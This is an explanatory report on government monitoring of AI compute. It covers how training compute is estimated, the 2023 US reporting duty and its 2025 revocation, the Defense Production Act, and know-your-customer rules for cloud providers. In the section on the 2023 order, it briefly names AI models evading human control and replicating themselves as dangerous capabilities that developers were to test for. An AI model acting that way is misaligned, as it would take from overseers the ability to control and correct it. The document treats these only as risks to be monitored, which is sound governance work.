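# Reporting duties and registers for large AI training runs and data centers, and whether they last

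## What governments need to know to monitor AI computing

Companies train large AI models by running thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months. Since 2023, the United States, the European Union, China and several US states have adopted or proposed rules that require companies to tell a public authority which models they build, how much computing power goes into them, where the hardware is, or who rents it. Most of these rules give the authority only partial information and do not limit what anyone may train. Some have already ended, including the 2023 US federal reporting duty, which ended in January 2025.

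Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, and lawmakers can set a compute threshold, the level at which a duty begins, in either unit (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). The 2023 US order set thresholds of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster, meaning many AI chips joined by fast networking so that they can work on one run. The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

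### Why large training runs leave traces

Chips are easier to count than data or algorithms, which are easily copied, because chips are physical objects and a frontier training run needs a great many of them in one place. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, before cooling and networking. A data center for such a cluster can cost several billion dollars, and its builder has to obtain permits and secure a power supply. An authority that wanted to count chips could begin with the order books of a handful of firms, because the supply chain is also narrow. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produces, and in 2024 Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics processors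 (GPUs), the main type of AI chip.

Large runs also take time to prepare. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission, places infrastructure planning three to twelve months before training starts and model design one to three months before. In roughly the last two weeks before training, the developer has a final configuration and has committed the hardware. The run itself typically lasts two to six months. An authority could therefore ask about a run well before it starts, when the company already knows roughly what it will do.

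Satellite images may show a data center, but they do not show what runs in it, and most large data centers hold general-purpose machines. An owner could also hide a data center underground, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. If developers learn to spread a single training run across many sites, the run will be harder to detect from outside.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

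The first method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the model makes a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter, and then a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters and takes about four. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

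Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the US one, so the model would have triggered the European duty but not the American one.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a real model of about this size, the shortcut comes within about 6% of a detailed count. Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a count that allowed for long texts. The factor of six is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8, which would put the 400-billion-parameter example at 3.0 to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, still between the two thresholds. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token, so the formula counts only their active parameters.

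The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that they achieve in practice. It is usually 20% to 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose the developer in the example has 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100. At 40% utilization, they perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second and finish the run in about 65 days. At 20%, the same run takes about 130 days.

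The choice of method determines who can check the answer. The first method needs the model's design and the size of its training data, which developers guard closely. The second needs chip counts and hours, which also appear in a cloud company's bills, and Erben and colleagues recommend it to regulators partly for that reason. Its weakness is that the result depends on the utilization figure used. *Thomson* (2026), the developers' report on a family of language models, calculates the largest model's compute as 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, using utilization figures from the training of a smaller model. That is about 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30% would have given. An outsider who knows only the chips and the hours can still set a ceiling by assuming 100% utilization. Here that ceiling would have been 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the 10^25 at which the EU's notification duty begins.

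The two methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of two when analysts have to guess some of the inputs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. Errors of this size matter for a model close to the threshold but hardly matter for one at 3.6 × 10^25.

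Deciding which computing to count is harder than adding it up. Developers often train a model on text that another model has generated. Erben and colleagues would exclude the computing used to generate that text, though they note that the AI Act's recitals suggest including it. The European Commission includes it unless the data are publicly accessible, and it also counts discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the computing for all 100. The Commission excludes safety testing and failed experiments. Two companies that spend the same on hardware can therefore correctly report different totals.

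### Who holds the information

The developer knows the most about a training run, including the model's design, the amount of data, the run's purpose and, if it rents from several cloud providers, the total computing used across them. But it cannot measure the computing behind another company's model that it uses over the internet, and it can only forecast its own total until the run ends. A bigger problem is that a company that takes on extra duties above a threshold has a reason to keep its reported total below it.

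Many developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, an arrangement called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed commercial providers and read their privacy policies to learn what they record. For billing, a provider keeps the customer's name and payment details, the type and number of chips, and the hours of use. It also logs power draw and network traffic to maintain its clusters, and some providers log how busy each chip is. These records are enough to estimate how much computing a customer has used, and probably enough to tell a large training run from a service answering users' questions. In one research dataset, classifiers told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this is good enough in practice, since a false alarm could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

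A cloud provider normally cannot see a customer's code or data. It also cannot see what the customer does elsewhere, so if a developer splits a training run between two clouds, each provider sees only part of it. Customers can also falsify many of the details providers use to identify them.

The owner of the hardware knows how many chips it bought, where they are and how much electricity they use. But if it leases out the whole cluster, it may know very little about what the tenant computes. Sastry and colleagues therefore think a list of chip owners would give a regulator only limited insight.

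One company can fill all three roles. Meta runs data centers mainly for its own use, and Google both rents out chips and trains models. In such cases the authority has no second source for the figures. Heim and colleagues want the rules to treat a company's internal use like a customer's. That would close the legal gap, but the figures would still come from the company being monitored.

### Five kinds of duty and check

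Public debate often runs together five arrangements that leave an authority with very different things.

| Arrangement | What sets it off | What the authority has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | A single event, such as a model crossing a threshold | One dated record |
| Periodic report | The calendar | A series of figures to compare over time |
| Register | A new model, company, chip or facility, and later changes | A current list |
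| Know-your-customer (KYC) rule | A customer seeking a service | Often nothing until it asks, because the provider keeps the file |
| Verification | A doubt, a spot check or a schedule | Evidence that the reporting party does not control |

The know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires a provider to establish who its customers are and keep records of their identities, causes the most confusion. Heim and colleagues treat this record keeping as separate from reporting, since a provider can hold a file for years and hand it over only when the law compels it. Lawmakers can combine the two, as the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. Its rule would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs.

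Verification is the hardest to arrange. A regulator can ask a developer for both estimates, by model and by hardware, and compare them with the electricity used. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Such comparisons catch carelessness better than fraud, because the developer supplies most of the numbers. To catch skilled fraud, the regulator needs the cloud provider's records or access to the machines. Inspectors could visit data centers today, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits take a lot of labor and don't allow continuous monitoring.

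If nobody declares a run, the authority has no figure to check and would first have to know where the large clusters are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a proposed international agreement that aims to locate every non-trivial cluster of AI chips, and acknowledges that small secret data centers might still go undetected. That aim is close to full compute monitoring and far beyond what a notification duty alone achieves. Full monitoring means continuing, checkable knowledge of where large amounts of AI computing power are and what people use them for.

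### The case for visibility

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, made the fullest early case that governments should be able to see compute before they try to govern AI through it. They credit a 2018 work by T. Hwang with recognizing the importance of compute earlier. The US order, which also recognized it, came out four months before their paper.

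They argue first that if a law requires safety measures during the training of frontier models, a court can punish a firm for ignoring it only if somebody finds out. Agreements between states also often depend on each side being able to show that it complies. They add that governments need figures on compute to forecast what AI will be able to do and who will build it. They consider compute the practical thing to monitor because chips are far easier to detect, count and withhold than ideas or data. They propose four tools: estimates from public information, mandatory reports by developers and cloud providers, an international chip registry, and ways of monitoring workloads that protect privacy.

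Monitoring AI computing carries risks. A regulator that collects reports on it becomes an attractive target for spies, and workload monitoring could expose private data if governments design it badly. One view is that more openness between states usually calms a race but could sometimes speed it up. Critics also object that training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

The enforcement argument that a government needs visibility is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether any given report provides enough. The paper is too optimistic in describing computing power as "easily measured, reported, and verified". Measuring and reporting it is easy, at least for a cooperative company, but later work by Heim and by Erben suggests that verifying it depends on access to records and machines that most reporting duties do not provide.

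### Do partial duties accumulate or lapse?

If visibility is a first step, a government might reach full monitoring by adding modest duties one at a time. Officials would learn to read compute figures and companies would set up the accounting, making the next rule easier to introduce. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) similarly argues that checks the United States builds to enforce export controls would let governments try out tools that a later international agreement on AI may need.

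There is also a good case that reporting duties may not last. They burden a few powerful firms and bring the public little visible benefit until there is a limit to enforce, so a new government can easily cancel them. A duty that stays in force can still become outdated. Erben and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models unless someone revises it. Whether the duties adopted since 2023 will last is the central question about them.

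Whether a reporting duty lasts depends on more than its legal force, since a statute can remain in force after the office that administers it has lost its staff. It also depends on whether the authority still collects data, still has staff for the work, and can extend the duty without starting again, for instance by adding cloud providers or demanding evidence. The ability to extend the duty is the hardest of these to judge and sometimes matters most. A data center register that a government keeps for energy policy may be in force, up to date and well staffed, but contain nothing about who trains which AI models. Its use for monitoring AI then depends on whether officials can add that question to the form.

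## The US federal reporting duty of 2023 and its revocation in 2025

The US federal duty lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden created it on 30 October 2023 in *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on AI policy. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to obtain information from companies developing the most capable models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. Commerce surveyed developers in January 2024 and proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly. It had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

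### What developers and cluster owners had to report

The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

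A company had to report if it was developing such a model or had shown that it intended to. It had to describe any training under way or planned, name who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters), and explain how it protected the training process and the weights. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence events, or replicate itself. The interim wording covered only tests already run, so companies that had done little testing had few results to report.

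The duty on cluster owners was shorter but applied more widely. Any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. A cloud company would have had to report even if it trained nothing itself. It did not have to name its customers under this clause, although separate paragraphs of section 4.2 dealt with foreign customers.

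Nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities before training it, so a duty that covers planned training needs a figure that companies can calculate in advance. Section 4.2(b) supplied interim thresholds, which applied until Commerce defined its own:

- more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train a model;
- more than 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data;
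- a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in a single data center, with its machines joined by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The order gave no reason for setting the biological threshold a thousand times lower. But models of DNA and proteins are usually much smaller than chatbots, and biological weapons were among the dangers the order listed first.

### The cluster threshold in hardware

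An H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the cluster threshold corresponds to:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

At 40% utilization, those chips perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. The time they need to reach the training threshold is:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

A cluster just large enough to require reporting could train a reportable model in about a month, or in two months at 20% utilization. Based on Sastry and colleagues' figures, the 100,000 chips would draw more than 125 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking.

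The model and cluster thresholds covered different cases. The developer with 16,000 chips in the earlier example could reach 10^26 operations in about six months without owning a reportable cluster. A company with 100,000 chips might use them all to answer users' questions and never train a large model. For biological models, 100 chips would reach the threshold of 10^23 operations in the same 29 days, so a small company or a university could reach it.

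The order did not specify a number format for counting operations. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a company that counted 8-bit operations would have reached the cluster threshold with about 50,000 chips, about half as many as if it had counted 16-bit ones.

### Why the order rested on the Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to report their training runs, so the president needed an existing statute to impose that duty. The Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law, gives presidents broad powers over industry for national defense. They can make companies fill government contracts first and can finance the production of critical goods. They can also collect information, because using the Act well may require detailed knowledge of what domestic industry can do, as the Congressional Research Service's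 *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains.

The Act gives the president broad power to require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. It expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defense, which it defines to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Earlier presidential and departmental orders had passed this power down to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that handles export controls and industrial surveys. BIS also had standing approval to send out such surveys. It could therefore question AI companies without waiting for Congress or writing a new regulation, which mattered because the order gave Commerce only 90 days.

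In its notice of the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), BIS explained why AI models belonged in a study of the defense industry. It said that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to improve how their equipment maneuvers, and that makers of satellites and radar used it to filter out noise. More capable models would improve such products further, and other countries were working to adopt them, so BIS argued that US defense suppliers needed access to them too. The government therefore needed to know how many companies could build these models and whether it should encourage more to do so. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill, and secure enough that an enemy could not disable them. It also wanted the results of tests for dangerous abilities, because adversaries might use the same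 models against the United States.

This reasoning fits some of the questions better than others. The number of developers and the size of their clusters are ordinary subjects for an industrial survey. Tests of whether a model can copy itself have less to do with industrial capacity, so BIS needed the argument about adversaries to justify including them.

### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Shepardson (2024) reported in Reuters on 29 January that Commerce still planned to send the requests "soon" and that companies would have 30 days to respond. Some requests may therefore have gone out after the official date. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Reuters, "Any company that doesn't want to comply is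 a red flag for me."

Raimondo had also described the plan at an event of Stanford's Hoover Institution. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's summary of those remarks, companies would have to report the computing power they used, the ownership of the data fed to a model, and details of safety testing. The order's own list covers ownership of the weights rather than the data, and it omits training compute, although training compute determines which models are covered. The summary may reflect the planned questionnaire or a loose reading of the order.

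BIS wrote in September 2024 that it had collected information from companies through the survey, but it did not publish the number of respondents, their names or any totals. The Act forbids publishing such answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defense. BIS probably did not obtain a full list of large clusters, because it chose respondents as developers of models, and a company that owned chips only to rent them out was not a developer.

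### The proposed rule of September 2024

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 11 September 2024 would have turned a one-time survey into a standing reporting duty. BIS presented the rule as a way to check that models could withstand cyberattacks and carried limited risk of misuse (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

The duty would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and any individual located in the country. The definition of "company" included universities and research centers. Those covered would have had to notify BIS if they carried out, or planned to carry out within six months, either of two "applicable activities": a training run above 10^26 operations, or the acquisition or development of a cluster above the hardware threshold. BIS kept the main numbers of the 2023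 order but changed several of the conditions attached to them.

| Condition | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Training mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Network speed | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
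| Location of machines | A single data center | No such condition |
| Frequency | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |

Sparsity is a chip feature that skips some calculations involving zeros and can double the advertised speed. By excluding it, BIS stopped a cluster from counting as twice its ordinary size. The higher network speed would have left out some clusters with slower connections. The new location rule would have covered more clusters, since machines in several buildings would have counted as one if fast enough links joined them. This change was sensible because distributed runs are hard to detect. BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which is the convention behind the factor of six in the usual training-compute formula.

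Notices would have been due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. A notice on 15 April would have listed everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent detailed questions. The company would have had 30 calendar days to answer them, 14 days to correct any incomplete answers, and seven days to answer any further request for clarification, unless it obtained an extension.

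If a company that had already filed a report had nothing new to report, it had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. After that, its duty lapsed until it again had something to report. The confirmations would have let BIS distinguish a company that had stopped large-scale training from one that had stopped responding.

The questions had to cover the same subjects as the order's duty on developers, plus other matters of safety, reliability or national security. The list of required subjects left out a cluster's location and total power, which the order had explicitly required companies to report. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list was not exhaustive. The trigger for reporting was also narrower than the order's word "possess". It covered acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" a cluster, so on a strict reading a company that already owned one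 and added nothing might have had nothing to report. BIS's explanation of the rule suggests that it meant to include existing owners. On the strict reading, however, the rule would have recorded changes but not who already had the hardware, so BIS could not have built a complete register from it.

Companies plan most large projects months ahead, so with the six-month look-ahead BIS would usually have learned of a run before it began. But if a developer decided on a run just after filing, one as short as the 29-day example above could have started and finished before the next quarterly filing date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, raised this kind of problem in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024). MIRI supported the rule but proposed extra reports for significant unexpected developments and a reporting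 frequency tied to the typical length of large training runs.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. This range is surprisingly wide, given that BIS had surveyed developers less than eight months earlier. Confidentiality may have kept BIS from being more exact, or the survey may not have gathered enough information about clusters.

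### Objections to the order and the rule

Opponents first attacked the order's legal basis. According to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, a trade press article that draws on Politico's reporting, some argued that there was no national emergency and that Congress had not written the Act, a Korean War law, for this purpose. The policy analyst Adam Thierer said the Act is "about production" and "not restriction". A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, noted that worries about discrimination and job losses had helped to motivate the order, but the order's reporting section relied on a law meant to secure the nation's defense.

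The emergency argument is weak against the Act's power to collect information, because the president may collect whatever is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act, whether or not an emergency has been declared. Thierer's point is stronger, but the 2023 duty did not restrict training or delay releases. It required companies to answer questions, which the Act expressly allows for studies of industry.

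It remains unclear how broadly "industry studies" can be read. A quarterly reporting duty with no end date, including safety tests for dangers far removed from any military product, goes well beyond a conventional count of factories and suppliers. A court might have accepted BIS's reasoning or struck out some of the questions, but the duty was revoked before BIS issued a final rule, which would have given companies the clearest target for a lawsuit.

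The survey would have been a small burden for a firm able to run 100,000 chips. BIS expected companies to spend 5,000 hours a year on it in total, about the working time of two and a half full-time employees. If all 15 companies had filed, each would have spent roughly 333 hours. BIS did expect more companies to cross the thresholds as the technology advanced, and suggested that updating the thresholds could limit the increase. But if it raised a threshold for this reason, the government would stop receiving reports on models that it had once considered important enough to report.

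One concern was that the reported information could be leaked or stolen. Companies would have to report their training plans, where they kept their model weights and how they secured their systems, all of which would be useful to a foreign spy. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. The Act's confidentiality clause, backed by a fine of up to $10,000, deters officials from leaking the information but does not protect it from hackers.

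Outsiders could not check what companies told BIS. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended a voluntary channel for reports from individual employees and third parties. Employees' reports would have given BIS a source that the company did not control, and the proposed rule had no other. BIS could demand a correction when an answer was incomplete, but the rule set out no procedure for discovering that a complete answer was false. The Act would have allowed inspections and sworn testimony, but BIS included neither in the rule. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information was $10,000, which is trivial for a company with a large cluster.

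### Revocation and what it left behind

Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office. Later that month he signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register (2025), which required three senior White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that hindered "America's global AI dominance", or propose to do so. While these changes were pending, they had to grant all the exemptions the law allowed.

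The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, but BIS kept its authority under the Defense Production Act and could legally have sent out another survey. Knowing who owns the country's largest clusters arguably serves the new policy too, since BIS had defended its rule partly on grounds of international competitiveness. But the new administration had described the old AI policies as barriers to innovation.

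The proposed rule never took effect, so there was no regulation to repeal, and BIS does not seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists regulatory and deregulatory actions completed in fiscal year 2025, does not include it among Commerce's entries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of Commerce's 2025 agenda, does not list it among planned or withdrawn rules, but covers only rules affecting international trade. BIS most likely abandoned the proposal without announcing it.

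Order 14179 does not mention the survey answers, and BIS has not publicly explained whether it kept, used or destroyed them. The Act's confidentiality rule did not depend on Biden's order, so revoking the order did not make the answers public. Any answers BIS still has describe the companies' plans as of early 2024. They are now of little use for monitoring because there are no later reports to compare them with, but they might help a future official design a new questionnaire.

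### Whether any model had crossed the threshold

In September 2024, BIS wrote that the training threshold exceeded the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use", citing an April 2024 count by the research group Epoch AI. No public record establishes whether any model's training had exceeded 10^26 operations by 20 January 2025.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and a model would need about 2.6 times its training compute to reach the reporting threshold. At the growth rate that Erben and colleagues estimate, training compute increases that much in seven to eight months, which suggests that a model would have reached the threshold in early 2025. A company ahead of Meta could have reached it sooner. At least one developer was therefore likely planning or running a reportable training run when the duty ended.

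Almost nobody had crossed the threshold, as critics could fairly have pointed out. But the duty also applied to planned models, so BIS could survey developers a year before that projected date. Having few companies to cover was also a practical advantage, because BIS could have worked out its questions and its handling of secret data with a handful of large firms before many others reached the threshold. Revocation ended that preparation about when the reports would have begun to describe actual models above the threshold. State legislators later reused the 10^26 figure.

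### The Defense Production Act's own expiry date

Most powers under the Act expire unless Congress renews them. At the time of the revocation, they were due to expire on 30 September 2025, more than eight months later, so expiry played no part in ending the duty.

Congress missed the deadline to renew the Defense Production Act, and most of the Act's powers lapsed from October until November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that never expire, and the power to require information is not among them. If Executive Order 14110 had survived and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had finished its rule, companies could have argued that they owed no report on 15 October 2025. A new law in November extended the lapsed powers to 30 January 2026, and Congress then extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according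 to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

The Act's long record is more reassuring. Congress has renewed provisions of it at least 53 times since 1950, though the Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years. Both parties find the law useful. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration used it in October 2026 to support a gas pipeline, power lines and an oil refinery, which suggests that Congress had extended it once more. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031, raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000, and bar presidents from using the information power to obtain sensitive personal data.

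A future president could therefore probably order a new survey of AI developers and cluster owners without a new law, and a successor could cancel it just as easily.

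## Identifying the customers of cloud computing and AI chips

Biden's 2023 order also covered foreigners who rent American computing power, whom a survey of American developers could not reach. Two paragraphs of section 4.2 required Commerce to make cloud companies report foreign customers that trained large models. These paragraphs extended an order that Trump had signed in January 2021, and Commerce combined the two in one proposed rule, which stalled. BIS later turned to its export-control powers instead, and in November 2026 it used them to make data centers abroad identify their customers.

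### Renting chips that export controls restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could have avoided the restriction by buying through subsidiaries elsewhere, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it. Since 17 November 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), exporters have needed a license to sell such chips to firms headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China), and to those firms' subsidiaries anywhere.

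A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy H100s without a license, but it could rent them. BIS had issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. A cloud customer sends data and gets results, while the chip stays where it is. A Malaysian data center that had lawfully bought 1,000 H100s could let the subsidiary use all of them.

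McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, that Megaspeed International, a Singapore data center company, was suspected of selling this kind of access to Chinese companies. Officials had no routine way to find out whether it was. No rule required cloud providers, even American ones, to verify their customers' identities.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

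Before opening an account, a bank has to establish who the customer is and, if the customer is a company, who really owns it. The bank then watches for unusual transactions and reports suspicious ones to the government. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips. Microsoft had already suggested something like this.

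Their scheme would apply only to customers whose total operations exceeded a compute threshold. Providers could work out each customer's total from its bills. At 40% utilization, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a customer would reach 10^26 operations after roughly 69 million chip-hours. Providers would verify the identity of these customers, look for fraud and keep records. They would report a customer to the government only if it matched a high-risk profile that the government had drawn up. A unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold as training methods became more efficient.

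In July 2023 a member of Congress introduced a bill to ban Chinese use of controlled chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, which they thought would drive customers away from American cloud companies and push China to build its own supply. They also saw an advantage in renting out chips over selling them, because a cloud provider can see how much each customer uses and can cut off access at any time. A seller cannot take back an exported chip, and a buyer can pool many small purchases into a large cluster.

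Egan and Heim wrote that the approach needs no privacy trade-offs because providers already hold the usage data. This is right about chip-hours but less convincing about identity, since a provider that has so far asked for an email address and a credit card would also have to collect ownership records.

Evasion is a harder problem. A customer could divide its work among several providers to stay under the threshold, much as some bank customers split up large cash deposits. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to cooperate, and asked the government to explain how providers could share information without breaking antitrust law. A customer could also move to a provider in another country. Most cloud providers were American at the time, which gave a national scheme some reach, but Egan and Heim thought it would need foreign partners to work in the long run.

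The proposal left open whether the scheme should cover technology companies that train models on their own chips. If it excluded them, it would miss some of the largest developers.

### The orders of 2021 and 2023

Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office that term. It was aimed at hacking rather than AI training. Foreign hackers were renting American servers under false names, using them for an attack and then moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records. It also let the department restrict or ban accounts for particular foreigners, or for people in countries where many such attacks originated.

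Executive Order 14110 added two duties in October 2023. Under section 4.2(c), providers would have to report any foreign person who paid them to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Under section 4.2(d), they would have to make sure that foreign resellers of their cloud services also verified identities.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, section 4.2(c) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in a single data center capable of 10^20 operations per second. The duty on American developers did not have this second condition. A foreign customer could have reached 10^26 operations by renting 16,000 H100s in one data center for six months without triggering a report, because the cluster would have been below the 10^20 threshold.

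Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The president has to renew the emergency every year. The Act can support rules about foreign customers but offers little basis for monitoring Americans, so rules based on it could never have produced a full list of who trains large models.

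### What the proposed rule would have required

Commerce published its proposal on 29 January 2024. Only some of the information that providers gathered under it would have gone to the government.

| Part of the rule | Whom it concerned | What Commerce would have received |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification program | Every foreign customer, large or small | Nothing routinely, since the provider kept the file |
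| Reseller duties | Customers of foreign resellers | The reseller's written procedures, on request |
| Annual certification | Every American provider | A description of its procedures, with figures on its customers |
| Training report | Foreign customers able to train certain large models | The customer's identity and details of the run |

The identification program would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify the people who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Commerce would have let providers adapt their methods to their size and to the risks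 of their products.

The reseller duties were meant to help investigators identify the customers of foreign resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, notes that these resellers might not track who their customers are, so a legal demand for the names could produce nothing. Because Commerce could not easily regulate resellers in other countries, it planned to hold American providers responsible and require them to drop resellers that failed to comply.

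Once a year, each provider would have certified that its program was working and described its services, the number of its customers and its resellers. Over several years, these forms would have shown Commerce how the rental market was changing, but not how many AI chips each provider had or which customers used the most.

The training report came closest to compute monitoring. A provider would have had 15 days to file one after learning of a transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a covered model. The report would have named the customer, estimated the number of operations, and given the expected dates of the run, the type of chip and the security measures protecting the model. Because the duty depended on what the customer could do with the chips, a report could have arrived before training began. The rule contained no compute threshold. The Secretary of Commerce would have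 set and updated the technical conditions separately, so the government would not have had to rewrite the rule each time models grew.

Violations would have carried the penalties of the emergency powers law. The maximum civil fine is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a willful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. A provider that rented out 100,000 chips for 29 days at $2 per chip-hour, a contract worth about $139 million, and failed to report it could have faced a civil fine of up to about $278 million. The maximum fine under the Defense Production Act was $10,000.

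### Objections from industry and on privacy

Commerce had asked for comments on the 2021 order in September of that year and received 21. Some commenters predicted that identity checks would fail because skilled hackers know how to evade them. This is a good objection for hackers, who need only a cheap server for a few days and can use a stolen card. But someone who wants to train a frontier model needs thousands of chips for weeks and will usually have to negotiate a contract worth millions of dollars, which makes a false name much harder to keep up. They are more likely to use a real company with hidden owners, and checking ownership takes more work than checking a passport.

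Most commenters also expected high costs. Commerce replied that it had allowed for differences in size and risk, and offered exemptions to providers that followed good practice in preventing abuse of their services. Other commenters thought exemptions would defeat the order's purpose. This objection has some merit for AI, because a provider can be very good at stopping hackers without knowing who owns the company renting its largest cluster.

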